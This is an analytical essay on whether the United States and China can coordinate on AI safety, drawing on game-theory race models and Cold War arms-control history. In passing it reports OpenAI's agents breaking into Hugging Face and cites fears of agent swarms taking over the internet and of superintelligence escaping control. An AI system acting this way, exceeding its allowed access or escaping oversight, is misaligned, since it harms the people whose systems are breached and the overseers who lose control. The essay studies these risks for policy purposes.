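This result assumes that a country racing alone runs the same risk as two countries racing each other. That is right if superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it and however slowly. But if all the danger comes from haste, a country with no rival could take its time and build safely. Racing alone would then be worth 1 and holding back alone −1, whatever the value of p, while a race between the two would still be worth −9p. Once p passed one ninth, or about 11%, a country whose rival was racing would do better to hold back, and the prisoner's dilemma would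 become a game of chicken. So two officials who both put the risk of a race at 20% could reasonably disagree about what talks can achieve. The one who thought superintelligence dangerous even when built slowly would want to reassure China, while the one who thought the danger came from haste would want to make China give way.

### Would self-interest be enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to refute the case for racing using its own premises. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival, but argue that a race would threaten survival in three ways. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack data centres before it lost the ability to deter anyone. A system able to defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped control. Even if the system stayed under control,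 the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 11%. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the methods for checking it were far from perfect.

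That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that governments want only security, so winning has no value except as protection. If W is 0 in the formula above, the crossover is also 0, and any risk of catastrophe produces a stag hunt. But some Americans want to win for other reasons. David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and Amodei's "entente" was meant to spread liberal democracy as well as protect it. People with such aims may still be in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is small.

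Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could knowingly take a terrible risk. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the same officials would do better to stop.

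Two RAND studies fit this picture, and their mathematics differs less than their titles do on which game the race is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding growing catastrophic risks to a series of such games could create the conditions for cooperation.

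Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's own interests. In their model a country either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes that danger but costs it speed. The key number is C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with the benefit of a safe win. If the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and luck plays little part, their formulas give these results:

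- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each country pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the stag hunt begins at 0.8 and unconditional pausing begins at 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers both thresholds, because a country has less reason to take a risk for a prize it may never get.

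Suppose the United States is ahead by slightly more than the advantage China could gain by neglecting safety (0.2 against 0.15 on the model's scale). For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the United States then does best to pause even if China races. China does best to race, because racing against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It resembles the game of chicken, except that the country in the lead is the one that gives way.

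American reassurance wouldn't help in that situation, because China would be racing because it saw an opportunity, rather than out of fear. The United States would have to offer China something. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If both countries gain enough from the deal, they don't need an outside enforcer.

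Some of the Roussel model's assumptions favor pausing. It assumes that a pause removes all the danger, that the pausing country can still win the contest safely, and that no loser keeps trying to build a system that might also escape control. The paper's claim that the perceived harm from losing control is rising is also less convincing than its algebra. The claim rests on the open letters of 2023, the Bletchley summit, and the safety institutes that followed the summit. But the US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, and the alarm that revived talks in 2026 was mainly about hacking.

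Even if restraint would benefit both countries, they may not achieve it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a pause could last and finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome and that each country still has a reason to advance in secret.

### Is it safer to know how capable a rival is?

Talks can also reveal how good each country's AI is, which might calm a race or make it worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest well-known model of this problem. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

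Teams differ in what they know, and the model also includes "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
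| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, more knowledge means more danger. If everyone knows everything, the leader can see exactly how close the second team is. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is only 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A highly capable team that knew only its own strength would assume it was probably well ahead and take more care. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

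The third row is an exception. When cutting corners can easily outweigh capability and the teams are only moderately hostile, they are safer if they know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. Governments couldn't choose the safest column, in which teams don't even know their own capability, because every serious developer tests its models.

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster whenever there is any. If everyone knows everything and μ is 2, halving enmity cuts that risk from 42% to 23%. This argument for dialogue doesn't depend on promises, because officials who came to see a rival's success as merely unwelcome would have less reason to cut corners. The model can't show whether meetings have that effect, and the Geneva meeting of 2024 doesn't seem to have had it.

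Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, challenged the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Because research involves luck, they added a measure of how decisive a lead is. If two countries' scores differ by 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a country's chance of winning, so even close rivals are careful.

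This reverses much of the earlier finding. In the case they plot, it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own if decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous if it is higher. They also found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser can affect the chance of disaster, because each country then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them.

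Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. The US Air Force expected them to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Accurate information would have reduced the fear behind that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the Americans learned that they were slightly behind and sped up their own programme, launching a satellite about four months later. Examples chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, and the satellite race didn't put the world at much risk of an accident.

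Learning about a rival therefore reduces risk when it corrects an exaggerated fear or shows that the gap is too wide to close by cutting corners. It increases risk when two hostile countries discover that they are close and both think a small lead will decide everything. But a wide gap isn't always safe. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a moderately hostile country that is behind won't use a risky technology until it has caught up, while a very hostile one may use it before then.

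For the United States and China, most of this information is already public. Anyone can test a released model and estimate how far behind China is. Talks could reveal more about unreleased models. If Beijing learned that an American laboratory was about to automate its own research, and believed that a few months' lead would then become permanent, the news could start the kind of race the talks are meant to prevent. If Washington learned that China had no secret superintelligence project, it might relax, though perhaps only a little, since Qian found nobody in Washington who could name a comfortable lead.

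Timing also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, German and Soviet physicists published important work on nuclear fission while a bomb still seemed distant. The Americans began hiding their results around 1940, as a bomb seemed more likely. If AI follows the same pattern, sharing information about capabilities will become riskier as superintelligence seems nearer. The dialogue would be safer if it concentrated on precautions and accidents and avoided comparing the strength of unreleased models.

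### Do these games describe the real race?

A country is not a single player, because its president, ministries, army and voters want different things. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may prefer a short-term success to the country's long-term interest. The games are still useful if the payoffs are those of the people who decide, but promises become weaker when those people change. Suppose Beijing is 80% sure that the current American president would keep an agreement and 50% sure that the next one would. It is then only 40% sure that the agreement will survive both. In the example above with a 20% risk of catastrophe, it needed to be 44% sure, so it would race.

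Companies rather than governments build the models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would race one another even if China had no AI industry. In the Armstrong model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when all teams have full information. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that countries guide the companies' choices. That is a large assumption for the United States, because Trump said in September that he wanted to leave AI where it was.

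Governments can pass laws that bind their own companies and punish those that break them, but they can't do this to each other. A prisoner's dilemma among American companies is therefore easier to solve than one between Washington and Beijing. It would also need to be solved first, because a president who won't restrain American companies can't offer to restrain them in a deal with China.

The most serious objection is that the payoffs are guesses. Nobody has measured the value of superintelligence to China or the probability that it would escape control. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15% is a judgement based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks and overestimate what the winner would gain. Emery-Xu,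 Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

It is also uncertain whether China is playing this game. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but might start if American talk of a race convinces it that it has to. They also take seriously the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If so, agreeing that the danger is real won't be enough to make them hold back.

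The guesses at least show which disagreements matter most. Suppose the United States puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and China puts it at 20%, and they otherwise share the values used above. The United States is then in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever China does. China would prefer to hold back, but it will race too because it knows the United States will. No promise from China can change the American choice, but evidence that the risk is higher than 5% could.

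Evidence of danger is also easier to check than a promise, because the other side can repeat the test on its own models. The other side would need to do this, since each country has a reason to exaggerate the danger to slow the other down. Chinese officials who suspect a trap are more likely to believe a test that Chinese researchers have run.

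## What does the record of earlier talks between rivals show?

Nobody can measure the payoffs in those games, so people on both sides of the debate also argue from history. Supporters of talks point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, rules for their navies and limits on some weapons while each was preparing to destroy the other. Sceptics point to agreements that failed or that one side secretly broke. NIPP, a think tank near Washington, argues that technology races are about politics and that American and Chinese goals for the world order are "fundamentally at odds" (NIPP 2026). American and Soviet goals were at least as far apart when those countries reached their agreements, so conflicting goals can't settle whether talks are useful.

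### Scientists and missile defence

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 as private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. By the early 1960s some of the Americans had come to fear anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles. If one country built such defences, the other could build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous, because they would work best against the few missiles that survived a surprise attack, which would give each side a reason to attack first.

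Soviet scientists didn't accept this at first. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) write in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Americans "worked hard to persuade them". They did much of this in a smaller Soviet-American group that met from 1961 to 1975. Its Soviet co-chair, Mikhail Millionshchikov, seems to have doubted the argument in January 1964 but become more open to it by the end of that year.

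In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country defences at only two sites, later reduced to one, so neither could protect its whole territory. According to *Communicators in the Cold War*, the American scientists had brought about "a radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. A presentation at ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, quotes a Soviet report from September 1972 that credits Pugwash proposals with this treaty and five other agreements. But Millionshchikov wrote the report, and Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to justify continued government support for his group.

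Other evidence suggests the scientists' talks mattered less. When President Lyndon Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea, three years after Millionshchikov had apparently accepted it. By 1972 Soviet leaders may also have decided that their own system would never work well, in which case they gave up little. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel says the scientists convinced the Soviet leadership, but that Richard Nixon also had to give up the American system in exchange for limits on the Soviet one.

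Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, explains the agreements of this period mainly by the superpowers' shared interests. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, especially West Germany, and both had restless allies and publics tired of paying for the Cold War. On this account, leaders wanted an agreement anyway. The scientists probably helped by giving Soviet officials a respectable argument for one, from people they trusted, when the officials were ready to use it.

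The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held until the United States withdrew in 2002. The arms race continued under the treaty, as the Soviet Union kept adding warheads and both countries made their missiles more accurate. In 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained that negotiators had spent years counting weapons while neglecting the technology that made a first strike more tempting. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, argues that governments often use such negotiations to gain an advantage. The existence of talks therefore does not prove that two rivals have become more cooperative.

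### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The next year, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the first American message, sent on August 30, 1963, was a typing exercise, and operators tested the link every day after that.

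The Moscow-Washington hotline was first put to serious use in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Washington used it to explain what its ships in the Mediterranean were doing. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that Moscow gave the line no special diplomatic significance and used it for much more than its founders had intended. They conclude that a hotline is a poor way to negotiate in a crisis, and that it loses much of its value if ordinary diplomacy can't keep up. For example, a leader may receive a message within minutes but wait hours for an ambassador's report on what it means.

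The hotline didn't stop later crises from escalating either. In October 1973, during another Middle East war, the United States put its nuclear forces on higher alert even though the hotline was working. *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?* says there is no evidence that the hotline ever averted a nuclear disaster. Such evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can observe a war that didn't happen. The safest conclusion is that the hotline served its purpose of speeding up messages.

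War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) traces a line from the hotline to a more routine channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open in 1987. Their staff exchange notices about missile launches and other military activity, so they are used to communicating before anything goes wrong. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but by then Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked thousands of emails.

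### Locks, ships and test sites

**Locks on weapons.** A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s and, unusually, explained the idea to the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so better Soviet locks made the United States safer. The Soviet Union adopted its own controls, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

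RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from this case. Earlier contact between experts made the sharing possible, and the Americans had to take care that a safety measure didn't also improve Soviet weapons. That worry grew as the locks became more complex and more closely tied to warhead design. When China reportedly asked for the technology in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused.

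**Encounters at sea.** In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and cut across each other's paths. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped against an American one in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required captains to stay clear, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

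Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings mostly continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sailors on both sides could see a violation, and neither navy had to reveal secrets to comply. The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters Moscow claimed.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years because they couldn't agree on how to measure the size of the explosions. Seismometers could estimate it from far away, but the Reagan administration preferred to bury a cable beside the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it. That method required inspectors at the test site.

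According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, four American and Soviet physicists broke the deadlock by proposing that each country set off a bomb while teams from both countries measured the explosion both ways. One of the physicists, Tom Cochran, worked for an American environmental group that had already placed seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in Nevada and Kazakhstan in 1988. It showed that seismic measurement worked, and the two governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

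This is the best evidence that unofficial scientists can influence rival governments, because every step is documented. The scientists identified a technical question that was blocking an agreement, proposed a test that would answer it, and persuaded both governments to run it. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted better relations by then, and the same proposal would probably have failed five years earlier.

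**Work between laboratories.** After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Americans feared that unpaid guards and scientists might sell plutonium or their skills. American and Russian weapons scientists together installed fences, detectors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. This work improved security for about two decades, but most of it stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes nuclear exchanges between the United States and China that followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was well ahead and China was a latecomer "eager to learn". Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who also took part in similar work with Russia. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began their own programme in the 1990s, but it ended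 when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The US and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, rivalry has since "derailed official engagement" there, though experts met at the centre unofficially in July 2026.

### Two failures

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy them once inspections and punishments were in place, and no country could veto the punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

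Each demand made sense for the country making it. The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its laboratories and stop its bomb project while the United States kept its weapons and knowledge. The Soviet sequence would have required the United States to disarm before it could check anything. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A different sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb and didn't want to let inspectors in.

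The Biological Weapons Convention failed in another way. The two superpowers and many other countries signed it in 1972, promising never to make or keep germ weapons, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

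Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but nobody could show them that without inspections. Millionshchikov's report also counted this convention among Pugwash's successes.

### What the United States and China have tried

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. They did not forbid ordinary spying. The agreement would have allowed a breach the United States had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers whom officials linked to China took the personal records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency.

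Chinese hacking of companies fell sharply for a while. FireEye, an American security company, counted about 60 break-ins a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing soldiers who hacked for private profit. Hackers may also have become harder to detect. In August 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions, which gave Beijing a reason to make a deal before Xi's visit.

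So the agreement may have reinforced a decline in Chinese hacking that pressure had already started. The improvement didn't last. In 2018, during a trade war, American officials said China was breaking its promise and charged two more hackers. Their accusation could have been partly political, but private security companies were also reporting more attacks. The episode shows that Beijing can restrain Chinese hackers when it chooses to, but may stop if relations with Washington worsen.

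Military hotlines have a worse record. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, China suspended several military contacts to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. On February 4, 2023, after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who refused.

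The equipment worked in each case. Chinese officers have less freedom than American ones to speak without approval from political leaders, who may not yet have decided what to say. Beijing also uses silence as a punishment. Some Chinese strategists compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. They would rather American ships and aircraft stayed away from China's coast than have their crews feel safe operating near it.

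Rules for encounters have had the same problem. In 2014 the United States and China adopted rules resembling the Incidents at Sea agreement, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. The count is American, but the Pentagon released videos of some of the intercepts. The Soviet and American navies both benefited from rules because both wanted to operate freely around the world, but China benefits less from rules for encounters near its own coast.

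One encouraging exception began in October 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, saw intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after rioters stormed the US Capitol. The two generals had talked before. The Chinese officer took the calls, perhaps because he badly wanted to know whether the United States would attack.

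### What separates the successes from the failures?

Four conditions seem to matter: a shared fear, little to lose from disclosure, violations the other side can see, and rough parity between the two sides. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Shared fear | Little to lose by disclosure | Visible violations | Rough parity | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
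| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but other weapons multiplied |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Messages became faster |
| Weapon locks, 1960s | Yes | Yes, for early designs | No | No | Probably a little |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Joint test measurement, 1988 | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-Russian laboratories, after 1991 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, until relations broke down |
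| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly | No | Only with inspections | No | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weak | No | No | Yes | Not in the Soviet Union |
| US-China hacking agreement, 2015 | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | For a time, perhaps |
| US-China military hotlines | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |

The most consistent condition for successful talks is a shared fear. Where it was strong, the two sides found something useful to do even if one was much weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise bases confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps such as hotlines and notifications, on a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. The 2015 agreement rested instead on the threat of sanctions, and it lasted only as long as Beijing thought it worthwhile.

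Parity matters only for some agreements. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and both still wanted a hotline. But a limit on weapons can lock in the weaker side's disadvantage. This was a large part of the problem with the Baruch Plan, and the missile defence treaty came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Making a refusal visible helps only if someone is willing to act on it. China's refusal of Austin's call was publicly known in 2023, but Beijing faced no serious consequences. A voluntary measure is also easy to abandon. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which in 2023 stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. It adds that a break in routine can at least be a warning that something is wrong.

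Ten famous cases can't prove a rule, particularly when people chose them to win arguments. Some of the conditions also overlap. For example, leaders who share a fear are usually more willing to disclose information. The pattern is still a reasonable guide to which AI proposals precedent supports.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The record of earlier talks between rivals applies best to accidents, because neither the US nor China would want a war started by mistake, whichever is ahead in AI. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran, a false, AI-generated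 intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the US and China.

The Washington-Moscow hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement are precedents for the planned channel for AI incidents, which needs neither parity nor trust. But the US-China military hotlines show that China may not answer. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every day, and the naval officers who met each year under the Incidents at Sea agreement knew one another. An AI channel with similar regular tests and meetings would be more likely to work than one that both sides leave unused until an emergency.

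Limits on AI development have much weaker precedents because, as Kissinger and Allison noted, software is easy to copy and hard to count. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launchers at a missile defence site, and a country that wants to cheat needs years to build another site. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of what AI can do are often wrong, so the two countries may disagree about who is ahead. In the 1970s, Washington and Moscow could roughly agree on how many missile launchers each had. Large data centres are easier to find than models, but seeing a building does not show what its computers are doing.

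Safety ideas spread more easily because they are easy to copy. Explaining a weapon lock to Moscow took the United States almost no effort, and a good method for testing an AI model could spread just as easily. But an AI safety method can also make a model more useful, whereas a lock did little to make a weapon more useful.

Kissinger and Allison's other point, that private companies build AI, matters more. A government could carry out a promise about nuclear weapons by giving an order, but an order may not be enough for a promise about OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models. The 2015 hacking agreement is a closer precedent, because it depended partly on Beijing's ability to control hackers who sometimes worked for themselves. It suggests that China could make its companies comply if it chose to. The United States would probably need new laws to do the same.

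Biology is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, because its civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart. A power station and a bomb both use uranium, but inspectors can tell weapons-grade material from ordinary fuel. A vaccine laboratory and a germ weapons laboratory can look almost the same, which is how the Soviet germ weapons program Biopreparat stayed hidden. Similarly, an AI model that repairs software flaws can also exploit them, and the same chips can train a chatbot or a military planning system. If a ban on dangerous AI capabilities didn't include inspections, it would be much like the Biological Weapons Convention, because each country would have good reason to suspect the other of cheating and no way to check.

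China is closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946, but its developers are still months behind and short of chips. An American proposal to stop now and add inspections would therefore remind Chinese officials of the Baruch Plan, even if it were sincere. An agreement to pause at a capability that neither country has reached would be easier to defend in Beijing, though Chinese officials would still ask which country was likely to reach it first.

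CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, cautioned in 2021 that international competition has changed since the Cold War in ways that make confidence-building measures harder to adopt. The United States and China also have not had a scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. Cameron notes that Khrushchev gave up on confrontation after that crisis, which made the first test ban treaty possible in 1963. The Mythos model and the Hugging Face breach alarmed officials in 2026, but neither caused the fear of imminent death that people felt during the 13 days of the Cuban crisis.

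The superpowers also cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. According to Cameron, fear that India and others would build their own after China's 1964 nuclear test helped push the United States and the Soviet Union to compromise, and in 1968 they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China have a similar interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals and terrorists. But unlike the superpowers, which never gave their bombs away, Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models. Joining the United States in such an effort would therefore require China to restrict one of its most successful AI exports.

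## Should the United States keep its lead instead of coordinating?

Many people in Washington doubt that China would restrict its AI companies in return for an American promise, and think the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead. Some of them see little danger in AI itself. Others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, fear losing control of it and want a long lead to give American companies time to be careful. Supporters of keeping the lead also disagree about talks with China. Some see no use for them, some would talk only while weakening China's position, and some would deter Beijing by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

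### The argument for staying ahead

The argument has four steps:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States and other democracies.
2. Beijing would not keep a promise that nobody can check.
3. An agreement would therefore slow down only the country that obeyed it.
4. A long American lead would give time for safety work without anyone else's consent.

The Trump administration talks mostly about the danger of coming second. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Bessent said that if China led, nothing else would matter, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

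Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In a passage from his September essay that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects avoided disaster, he argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

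Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what China would be leading in. A country that wants drones needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers, and a better benchmark score doesn't provide any of them. China may be counting on this, since according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Beijing expects its models to stay a year or two behind and hopes to win by putting AI into more robots, factories and weapons.

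Superintelligence would change that calculation, because it could speed up every kind of military research at once. *Against Racing to AGI* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world. But Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and armies irrelevant. The systems that would make coming second most dangerous would also be the hardest to control, so winning would be dangerous too.

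The doubt about Chinese promises is better supported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing would probably break any limit on its AI and that nobody could verify one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that armed forces want abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking. Each country would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

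That is a good reason not to rely on an unverified limit on development, but it is a weak argument against the more modest proposals. If Beijing promises to answer a call about an AI accident within an hour, Washington can tell an hour after calling whether Beijing kept its promise.

Talks that set no limits also seem unlikely to slow anyone down. The dialogue that the two governments set up in September doesn't require any American company to wait, so it doesn't create the risk that worries Amodei, which is that Chinese companies might speed up while American ones hold back. He told CBS that this was the hardest dilemma in his plan, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Testing and safety work at home do delay American companies, but they would take just as long if the two governments never spoke. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025, before Amodei proposed slowing down on purpose,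 that even this work delays them very little compared with an American advantage in computing power worth one to two years.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei used to think a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which made progress much faster from about the summer of 2026. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei fears a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He believes an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

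To get that time, Amodei wants outside evaluators at every frontier company, then agreed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to get safety right, while one only just ahead would have to rush.

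But the lead is short, and American companies that slow down alone can gain only as much time for safety work as they lead by. Suppose they are eight months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. China catches up after 16 months, in which the Americans have made eight months' progress and gained the other eight months for safety work. If they stop completely, China catches up after eight months and the gain is the same.

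According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the United States slowed down until it had used up the whole lead, it would barely reach the lower end of the year or two he wants, and China would have caught up. ChinaTalk is more optimistic because it thinks Chinese developers learn so much from American models that they would probably slow down too.

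Anthropic has begun to slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's steps. It has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If every American company did that once, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead. But they haven't all done so, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so Anthropic's delay probably shortened the US lead by little or nothing.

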